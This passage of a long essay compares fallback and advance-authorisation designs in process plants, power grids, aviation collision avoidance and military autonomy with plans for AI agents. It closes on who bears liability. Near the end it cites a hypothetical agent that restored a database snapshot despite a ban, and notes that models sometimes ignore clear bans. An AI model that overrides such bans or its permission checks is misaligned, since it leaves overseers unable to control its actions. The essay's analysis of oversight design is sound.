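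Engineers calculate the trip setting from the fastest rate at which the tank can fill and the time the valve takes to close, using the same method as for the agent's spending trigger. Many plants use three sensors and act when two agree. After a trip, a person usually has to reset the system before production can restart.

A safety valve may sit open for years and seize without anyone noticing. If such hidden failures occur at a rate of *λ* per year and technicians test the valve every *T* years, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The chance that the valve doesn't work when needed is therefore approximately

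λT/2

With one hidden failure every 50 years, *λ* is 0.02. Testing every year gives a 1% chance of failure, and testing every five years gives 5%. The formula assumes that the test finds all faults and technicians repair them immediately.

IEC 61511 grades protections by how reliably they must work. When needed, a protection may fail at most one time in 10 at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3.

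Technicians sometimes have to bypass a protection, for example to replace a sensor without stopping the plant. If they bypass a level 3 protection for one week a year, it is unavailable about 2% of the time. Its overall failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to about 20 in 1,000, which meets only level 1. The standard therefore requires other measures to keep the plant safe during a bypass, and written procedures to control it. In practice, plants also limit how long a bypass may last and display an alarm until someone removes the bypass.

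Turning off an AI agent's permission checks is also a bypass. A company could require a named approver, a substitute protection and an automatic end time, so that checks turned off for one job don't stay off afterwards.

### Grid schemes that escaped review

Electricity grids use remedial action schemes, which respond to a fault by disconnecting lines, generators or customers following a plan agreed in advance. Without such a scheme, grid operators have to leave part of a line's capacity unused in case another line fails. *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a presentation to US regulators, recommends these schemes as a way to connect power plants and large customers quickly and cheaply.

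Suppose two lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, connect a power plant to a city. Without a fallback, the plant can send only 500 megawatts, because if one line failed, the other would have to carry everything. If a scheme disconnects half the plant's generators when a line fails, the plant can send 1,000 megawatts, but the grid then depends on that scheme working. A company makes the same trade if it lets an agent run unattended because it has a fallback plan.

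On 8 September 2011, the loss of one high-voltage line in Arizona started an 11-minute disturbance that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico. The US energy regulator and the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards found that two automatic schemes made the disturbance worse (FERC and NERC, 2012).

The first scheme, on the S Line between San Diego's grid and the Imperial Irrigation District's, was meant to protect a transformer from overload. The transformer was at only 38% of its normal rating when the scheme disconnected more than 400 megawatts of generation that San Diego was relying on, and then the line itself. San Diego had to draw even more power from the north. A second scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear plant, then cut off that supply, and San Diego lost power.

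The S Line scheme operated as its settings required. Its owners had installed it when the district had only one transformer there, and hadn't revised it after adding another. When the investigators simulated the scheme disconnecting the line but not the generators, the second scheme did not operate and only the irrigation district lost power.

Both schemes went unreviewed because of how they were classified. The western region's grid organisation had classed the S Line scheme as local, which exempted it from periodic assessment. Southern California Edison, which owned the second scheme, called it a "safety net" and believed it didn't have to study its effects. The investigators found that even triggering this second scheme accidentally could black out San Diego when demand exceeded 3,500 megawatts, as it had for 851 hours in 2010, about 10% of the year.

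Some automatic protections also had thresholds that looked cautious but left operators too little time to act. Equipment can often carry an overload for several minutes before it gets dangerously hot, which gives operators time to reduce the flow. But the irrigation district had set two transformers to disconnect at 127% of their normal rating, not far above their emergency rating of 110%. After the Arizona line failed, their load jumped to 130%, and both disconnected in less than 40 seconds. The district later agreed to raise the setting to 150%.

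### What the grid standard requires

NERC's current standard for these schemes is PRC-012-2, which FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out these duties:

| When | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Before a scheme starts or changes substantially | The reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, reviews it, normally within four months. The owner must resolve every problem it finds. |
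| After the scheme operates, or fails to | Within 120 days, the owner helps to establish whether the trigger was appropriate, whether the scheme worked as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it did any harm |
| After anyone finds a deficiency | The owner helps to prepare a plan for correcting it within six months |
| At least every five years | A planning coordinator checks that the scheme still works and doesn't conflict with other schemes |
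| At least every six years | The owner helps to test it, or every 12 years if the scheme can't cause a widespread failure |

NERC chose the reliability coordinator as the reviewer because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. The coordinator also decides which schemes qualify as "limited impact", a label that brings lighter duties, so owners can't exempt themselves by choosing the label.

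For other schemes, the review must check that the grid stays stable if one faulty component triggers the scheme when it isn't needed, and that the grid still meets its performance requirements if one component fails when the scheme is needed. The database plan would fail the second test if both of its checks ran on the same server.

NERC's draft standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015) explains that schemes need periodic evaluation because changes to the grid can alter their effect. Five years between evaluations is still a long time. In the earlier model of drift, a plan with ten independent assumptions would have a 90% chance of staying fully up to date for five years only if each assumption failed about once in 475 years. The grid standard partly makes up for this by requiring an analysis each time a scheme operates, but that doesn't help with schemes that never operate.

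Substantial changes to a scheme, including changes to the conditions it monitors, its actions or its logic, need a new review, but a change to a threshold alone doesn't. NERC's example is lowering the power flow at which a scheme becomes active from 500 to 450 megawatts. This exemption avoids a lot of paperwork, but the 2011 blackout shows that thresholds can matter a lot.

The new duties also took a long time to arrive. Texas RE (2025), the reliability body for Texas, lists 1 January 2026 as the date for the first five-year evaluations under the standard, more than 14 years after the San Diego blackout. The western region, though, widened its definition within a month of the blackout to cover the kinds of scheme it had left out.

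### A wrong setting in the field

NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018) describes a scheme that failed to operate properly. On 9 August 2017, a technician was preparing a line for a month of work on one of its switches. Assuming the switch was open, the technician changed the position of a relay that reported the switch's state to other equipment. The relay then reported the switch as open when it was actually closed.

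That one error both activated a protection that could mistake ordinary power flow for a fault and stopped the remedial action scheme from detecting the loss of the line. The company normally received no signal when part of a scheme was disabled in this way, so nobody noticed.

The line went back into service early the next morning. By midday, the flow on it had risen enough to trigger the protection, which disconnected a healthy line. The scheme should then have disconnected a second line immediately, but that line stayed connected for another 58 seconds. A large part of the company's system separated from the rest of the grid, and customers lost power.

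An alarm for a disabled scheme might have caught a setting that someone had changed the day before, which a test every six years would probably have missed. NERC recommends that companies consider adding such an alarm. The database monitor should likewise send a regular signal that it is ready, and the migration should stop if that signal stops. The check for the signal should run independently of the migration software, or one wrong setting could again cause both the emergency and the failure of the fallback.

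### A language model that restores power

After an outage, grid operators must decide which customers to reconnect and in what order. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) proposes using language models to help with this, but limits them to four types of action: reconnecting a load, repairing a line, closing a switch between lines and starting a local generator.

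Ordinary software first lists the actions currently possible. The models combine these into several plans, and a simulator checks each plan for overloads and unsafe voltages. A model then picks a plan, but the system carries out only the first step before checking the grid again and making new plans.

The fallback starts if a model gives no answer, returns an unreadable one or picks something that isn't on the list. If the models have produced no usable plans, software builds some from the same list of actions. If the failure comes when a model should be choosing among plans, software picks the one with the highest score:

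λ₁ × priority-weighted load restored + λ₂ × critical loads restored − λ₃ × voltage violations − λ₄ × line overloads

The grid's operators can adjust the four weights used to score plans. A plan that breaks a limit can still get the highest score. With all weights equal to 1, a plan that restores 6 units of weighted load and 3 critical loads with one overload scores 8, while a plan that restores 4 units and 2 critical loads with no overload scores 6. A final check of the chosen action protects against this. If the action would break a limit, the simulator cancels it and returns to the previous state.

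This design is a good example for other agents because the fallback has no more freedom than the system it replaces, but all the evidence comes from simulation. In the largest test network, with 118 connection points, the models always gave readable answers, so the fallback for unreadable answers never ran. It also wouldn't start if a model gave a readable answer that was a poor choice.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

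Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. On the aircraft described here, the pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves, and TCAS was designed for them to begin within five seconds.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The only controller on duty at the screens in Zurich was busy with another flight and noticed the danger late. BFU, the German accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed, in UTC:

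| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft start to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
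| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The aircraft collided at 21:35:32. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, which also told them to descend. They would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. Five seconds before the impact, the Tupolev was about 900 feet below its original height, so it would have passed well under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, it would have passed above the Boeing.

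The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. Their airline's manual forbade manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and called the climb instruction a recommendation. The crew had studied TCAS in theory and practised in a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator.

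TCAS deserved priority because the two units had fresher information about each other than the controller had, and the crews had no time to discuss which source to believe. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. He told the Tupolev that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already begun to descend, and he gave the wrong direction for it. The BFU concluded that pilots must follow TCAS instructions without delay and tell the controller afterwards.

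FlightGlobal reports that investigators of the Ueberlingen collision recommended that international rules require pilots to follow instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, whatever the controller says. *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, also from FlightGlobal, adds Eurocontrol's view that these instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees, according to Code7700, a pilots' reference site.

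The machine's priority covers one kind of manoeuvre and usually lasts less than a minute. When TCAS announces that the conflict is over, the crew return to the altitude the controller assigned. The database plan can reasonably give priority to the person instead, because an engineer who is awake can examine the same readings the monitor uses and has minutes to decide. Everyone, including the second engineer who might switch writes back on, has to know beforehand which one has priority.

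### What AI agents lack

Unlike these systems, an AI agent usually has no known safe state, but the older industries didn't always start with one either. A reactor needs cooling after shutdown, and switching off a whole grid is the disaster its operators are trying to prevent. Engineers had to create acceptable states by adding backup pumps and choosing which customers to disconnect. The shop's holding queue similarly makes a paused database tolerable for a few hours.

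An agent also has a much wider choice of actions. A reactor protection system can carry out only the actions built into it, and TCAS can instruct pilots only to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. An agent with a command line can do almost anything its account permits. This is the easiest difference to remove, because the fallback can be narrow even if the agent isn't. A separate monitor that can only pause one database is more like a reactor trip than a language model, and engineers can analyse it with methods such as runtime assurance.

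Failure records will take longer to build. WECC's *What is Event Analysis?* describes how companies on the western North American grid voluntarily help review disturbances, which include a separate category for failed remedial action schemes. NERC publishes the lessons. Its account of the 2017 collapse doesn't name the company, and this anonymity probably makes others more willing to report. The reports on AI agents cited so far come from developers, users and researchers, who describe failures in different ways and rarely say how often a fallback worked.

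Records also go out of date faster for AI. The physics of a reactor doesn't change between accidents, but engineers may learn little about a new language model from its predecessor's failures. Records of faulty plans should stay useful longer, since a missing gate or an outdated threshold causes trouble whichever model is running. Even good records help only if people act on them. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, 17 months before the Überlingen collision.

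The database plan also has no outside reviewer who can refuse it. Daniel Reyes approves it, but he works for the company and wants the shop open. An agent that writes a new plan for every task could not wait for a four-month review like the grid's, but such a review could be worthwhile for a few plans that a company reuses, especially those that could affect other companies. A cloud provider would be well placed to notice when many customers' fallbacks depend on the same service, much as a reliability coordinator can see conflicts between neighbouring grids. Unlike the coordinator, though, the provider would have a commercial interest in approving its customers' plans.

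## How do armed forces authorise action in advance?

Armed forces face a harsher version of the database problem. The person whose approval they need may be dead, possibly killed by an enemy to prevent a response. An attack may also come too quickly for anyone to consult a superior. Governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders mainly by delegating authority to other people, and for very fast attacks by delegating it to machines.

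### Eisenhower's advance authority

In 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances without asking him. The main trigger was an attack on the United States or its forces. A gate limited the authority to cases where "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his successor.

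That condition was often met. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of each day. Felt had passed similar authority to his subordinates, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. At those times, the main remaining safeguard was a local commander's judgement that an attack had begun.

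Peter Feaver, a political scientist, told Congress in 2017 that advance authority may frustrate an enemy planning a first strike, but that it raises the risk of unauthorised or confused use. Simple arithmetic suggests how to balance the two. Suppose each commander has a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of using the authority wrongly, and that all these chances are independent:

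| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of wrongful use within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 3% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. The first few commanders provide nearly all the protection against losing the leadership, while each further one adds about the same risk as the last. On these figures, delegating further would have been hard to justify as insurance against an attack on Washington, so Felt's decision to do it makes more sense as a way to let isolated ships and bases defend themselves.

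Another American plan, called Furtherance, prescribed the same action for situations that needed very different responses. Until October 1968, it authorised a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or unavailable, whoever the attackers were and even if they had used conventional weapons. President Lyndon Johnson then approved changes that called for a limited response against the appropriate country.

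The public learned about Eisenhower's instructions only in 1998, when the government partly declassified them at the request of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Other records in the Archive's collection show that Eisenhower played a central part in reviewing the instructions and worried about reckless or accidental use. Ellsberg pointed out that keeping such authority secret weakened its main purpose, since an enemy who doesn't know about it may still hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president.

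It is unclear how much of this authority remains. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a nuclear security expert, said that President Clinton quietly reduced it around 1993. In 2016, a State Department advisory board wrote that there was no such delegation, but that arrangements for when leaders can't be reached "might be an exception".

### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. Each letter is kept in a safe on board and tells the submarine's commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to decide in their place. The approval lasts only until the prime minister leaves office, when officials destroy the letters unopened.

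The existence of the letters is well documented, but their contents are secret. The options are thought to include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

The commander must first establish that the British state no longer functions. The full procedure is also secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. One missing signal would be poor evidence, because a broken aerial could also cause silence. Eisenhower's commanders might have had only minutes, but a submarine hidden at sea can keep listening for days because its missiles are in little danger and retaliation doesn't have to be quick.

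The submarines don't need a code from London to fire, so an attack on London can't disable them. But without that code, preventing misuse depends on discipline and on procedures that require several crew members to act together.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union tested a system called Perimeter in 1984 and put it into service in 1985. Its central component was a set of command rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles if an attack had destroyed the normal communication lines. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said publicly that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

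People disagree about who, if anyone, would launch the command rockets. The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications. In his version, leaders had to activate Perimeter during a crisis. The system then checked for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground shocks, and whether it could still reach military leaders. If it detected explosions and couldn't reach them, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch the rockets.

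Yarynich also said that Soviet planners considered a version without those officers and rejected it. Other accounts describe a mode that needs no human involvement, and many people use the system's nickname, "Dead Hand", to mean this mode. No public document establishes what the Soviet Union built or how the Russian system works now.

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made accidental war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning was true. That assurance reduces *L*, the loss from waiting, in the rule for acting without asking. The argument is reasonable, but leaders would have activated Perimeter in the kind of crisis where a nuclear accident and a communications failure might look like an attack.

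| | Eisenhower's instructions | Letters of last resort | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves in advance | The president | The prime minister | Soviet leaders, during a crisis |
| What must have happened | An attack, with no time to get the president's decision | The destruction of the government, and the deaths of two named people | Nuclear explosions, and no contact with military leaders |
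| Who acts | A senior commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority | A submarine's crew | Officers in a bunker or, in some accounts, nobody |
| Main protection against a mistake | The commander's judgement | Plenty of time to check | Several different signals and, in Yarynich's account, the officers |

### Defences that fire on their own

Warships use automatic defences because of how little time they may have. The curve of the Earth hides a missile that skims the waves until it is fairly close. For a radar *h* metres above the sea and a missile *m* metres above it, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can see the missile is approximately

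4.12 × (√h + √m)

A radar at a height of 20 metres can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds. One that flies three times as fast takes about 30 seconds. If eight of the slower missiles appear together, the crew has about 11 seconds for each, and the flight of the crew's weapons to their targets takes up part of that time.

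A warship's crew can authorise its weapons to fire in advance. On ships with the American Aegis combat system, the crew can enter rules about which targets to engage, and in its most automatic mode the system fires at any target that matches them. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has enabled that mode. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, a distance that a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds.

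Enabling such a mode approves one kind of action for as long as the mode is on. The approval is limited because the weapon can defend only the area around it and the crew can switch it off. The crew also knows more about current conditions than someone who approved the plan months earlier.

Even so, the weapon may fire at the wrong target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metallic strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the nearby USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the strips, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. Each defence worked roughly as designed, but the two interfered with each other, as the grid schemes did in San Diego.

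### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, also has an automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three people in them.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because of how the aircraft was flying. On the crew's screen, a missile appeared to be coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

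The battery's crew could check for a radio signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, but they received none. The inquiry thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see other units' wider picture of aircraft in the area. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

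According to the inquiry, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The classification rules were also too broad, since they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just those Iraq was likely to have.

People approved that launch, so fresh approval failed to prevent the shooting. In the second shooting, on 2 April, a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, a battalion commander ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The system was still in automatic mode, so it could then fire at once. If this account is right, the order to prepare had the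 same effect as an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It reported that the system had dealt well with Iraqi missiles, but that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. Even if Patriot recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, half of its alarms would be false because friendly flights were so much more common. Most of the database detector's alarms were false for the same reason.

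The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions, which would probably have helped in the second case. In the first case, the crew already had control but lacked the information to use it well, so better communications and narrower classification rules would have helped more.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only a target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected.

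The directive allows both kinds. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, said it didn't prohibit any particular weapon and called it "not a major policy change". The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so people can exercise that judgement when they decide where and when to activate a weapon.

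The two versions differ in some details that matter for advance approval:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its link, it must not choose new targets itself | The policy section has no separate rule |
| A weapon that can't finish within its limits | It must end the engagement or ask an operator. The limit is the time that commanders intended. | The same choice, but the limits also include the area and other conditions |
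| Senior review | Three senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use | The same two stages, with an explicit requirement to repeat both after substantial changes |
| Defences exempt from that review | Supervised systems that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from urgent or massed attacks | Also covers networked defences and the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

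The 2012 rule on lost communications prevented a weapon from gaining authority when its link failed. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the first version of the policy also listed "communications degradation" among the causes of unintended attacks. The 2023 policy section has no separate rule on lost communications, but this may matter less than it seems, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would need approval from senior officials. They could grant it, which the 2012 rule did not allow.

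A weapon that is required to end an engagement or consult an operator has to end it if the communications link is lost. An armed drone then needs somewhere safe to go or crash, as in the lost-link procedures for civilian drones. If a ship's defensive weapon stops during an attack, the ship may be hit. The exemption for local defence doesn't remove the requirement, but it shows that the Pentagon treats local-defence weapons as a special case.

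A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This requirement addresses drift more broadly than the grid standard, which exempts changes to a threshold alone. However, someone must decide which changes are substantial, and a small software update may change a learned model's behaviour in ways that nobody notices.

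Drift can also happen within a single mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group.

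The older the sighting, the larger the search area the approval could cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle would cover only about 20 square kilometres, because its area increases with the square of the time. A plan could set both a maximum age for the sighting and a maximum search area, and the directive's reference to limits on time and area would support that.

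The directive also doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines or systems that aren't weapons, so an AI agent that broke into an enemy's computers would fall outside it. It is unclear how the directive applies to software that recommends or assigns targets to other weapons.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that a chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a person initiates the action. The new arrangement would give the person monitoring a veto window if they had enough time to stop the action; otherwise, they would only learn what had happened.

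The doctrine suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present, so this needn't contradict the doctrine's suggestion about a possible future.

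On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon could have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

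The yearly review is a sensible response to drift, given that more than ten years passed between the first two versions. But the memorandum does not specify how much human control the new directive must require. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system could count as controllable even if nobody approved its individual actions. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop a supplier from withdrawing a capability during an operation, but it could also remove an outside check.

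On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also weigh the danger of delay. If they don't answer a request within 30 days, it isn't automatically approved, but the requester must report the lack of response to Hegseth's office.

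Congress may write some of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Weapons would have to let operators intervene or end an attack, include a fail-safe that allows manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would rule out an American version of a fully automatic Perimeter.

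The House of Representatives passed a defence bill in July. Its committee's version leaves more of these choices to the Pentagon. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the full Senate had not taken up its own bill by mid-November, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final version by 3 January 2027, the bills expire.

### The case for and against more autonomy

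Supporters of greater autonomy in weapons argue that a weapon that needs constant contact with a person is easy to defeat. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that jamming, distance or terrain can cut the link to a drone and make it useless. As a partial remedy, many drones in the war between Ukraine and Russia have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 100 kilometres an hour, that distance takes 18 seconds. A person has usually chosen the target before the AI takes over, so circumstances have little time to change before the strike.

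Bondar and Mande also argue that robots keep soldiers out of danger and that one operator can't direct thousands of drones by hand. They warn that Russia is learning from autonomous weapons in combat while the United States deliberates. Their evidence for this is uneven, because they describe Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems but also write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself. Their argument about jamming is stronger, but it better supports letting a drone finish an attack on a target someone has chosen than letting the drone choose the target.

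They nevertheless want to expand Directive 3000.09 so that software that selects targets and directs other weapons counts as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs only on a server. This would close a serious gap, since reviewing each drone separately wouldn't reveal a mistake in the program that controls them all.

Critics doubt that the technology is reliable enough and that human judgement will survive pressure to act quickly. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that a Pentagon memo from January apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. That may overstate the memo's effect, because Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon's directive still contained the requirement. Anthropic, which supplied AI to the Pentagon, refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the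 models weren't yet reliable enough. In response, the Pentagon moved to cancel the company's contracts.

Some former officials are less worried by the new policy itself. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the June memorandum. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, agrees that it isn't a dramatic break but warns that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen". He thinks three months is enough for modest changes to the directive but not for a thorough rewrite.

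Some evidence suggests that oversight is already thin. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use, and officials on four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, but the answers about monitoring are worrying if AI is to start actions under human supervision.

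The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by October 2027. International rules are unlikely before then. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, but any agreement needed everyone's consent, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The countries agreed to work on proposals for two more years, and these may turn out to be voluntary.

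## Who answers for a plan that ran on its own?

A commander who switches on an automatic weapon can expect to answer for what it hits. It is less clear who answers for the database pause, because several people shaped the plan and all of them were asleep when it ran. If the alarm was false and the shop turned away 3,600 orders, the blame could fall on Daniel Reyes, who approved the plan, on the company that deployed the agent, on the developer of the AI model, or on Maria Olsen, if she let the plan go out of date.

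### Claims from outside and blame inside

Customers have a contract with the company, so they will claim against it. Employers generally answer for what their staff do at work, and customers would gain little by pursuing Reyes or Olsen personally. The company can't avoid the claim by blaming its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Regulators also tend to act against the company, as California's did when they suspended Cruise's permit.

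Inside the company, a useful starting point is that responsibility should follow control. The International Bar Association's *Technology and the law* applies this principle to platforms and cloud providers, which often control transactions while describing themselves as neutral. Control over the database plan was divided:

| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The plan ran as written, but the alarm was false | Reyes, if he knew how likely that was |
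| The read-only command left old connections open | Olsen's team, which should have tested it |
| Orders had tripled since the approval | Olsen, who had to keep the plan up to date |
| The agent restored a snapshot despite the ban | The company, which left it the permission, and perhaps the developer |

Reyes runs the shop and isn't a database engineer, so his approval should cover only the risks the team explained to him. Otherwise he could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. If he approved the plan without reading it, he has less of an excuse.

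The developer is harder to hold responsible, because software contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay and the company chose the agent's permissions. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for defects without proving fault, but it covers only products sold after 9 December 2026. It also protects only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the shop couldn't claim under it for lost order records.

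The developer should bear more of the blame if its model ignored a clear ban, since the company using the model can't retrain it. But tests have shown that models sometimes ignore clear bans, so a company that leaves a dangerous permission in place can't reasonably put all the blame on the developer.

### When a human agent exceeds instructions

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can usually commit the principal to contracts. Under a doctrine called agency of necessity, English law and the legal systems descended from it can let an agent exceed instructions in an emergency. Vollans explains in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that the doctrine addressed the problem of ships' masters who needed money in foreign ports and couldn't reach the owners.

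A textbook extract from Thomson Reuters (2021) gives four conditions. Someone must have entrusted the agent with property, the action must be commercially necessary, contacting the owner must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the agent must act in good faith in the owner's interest.

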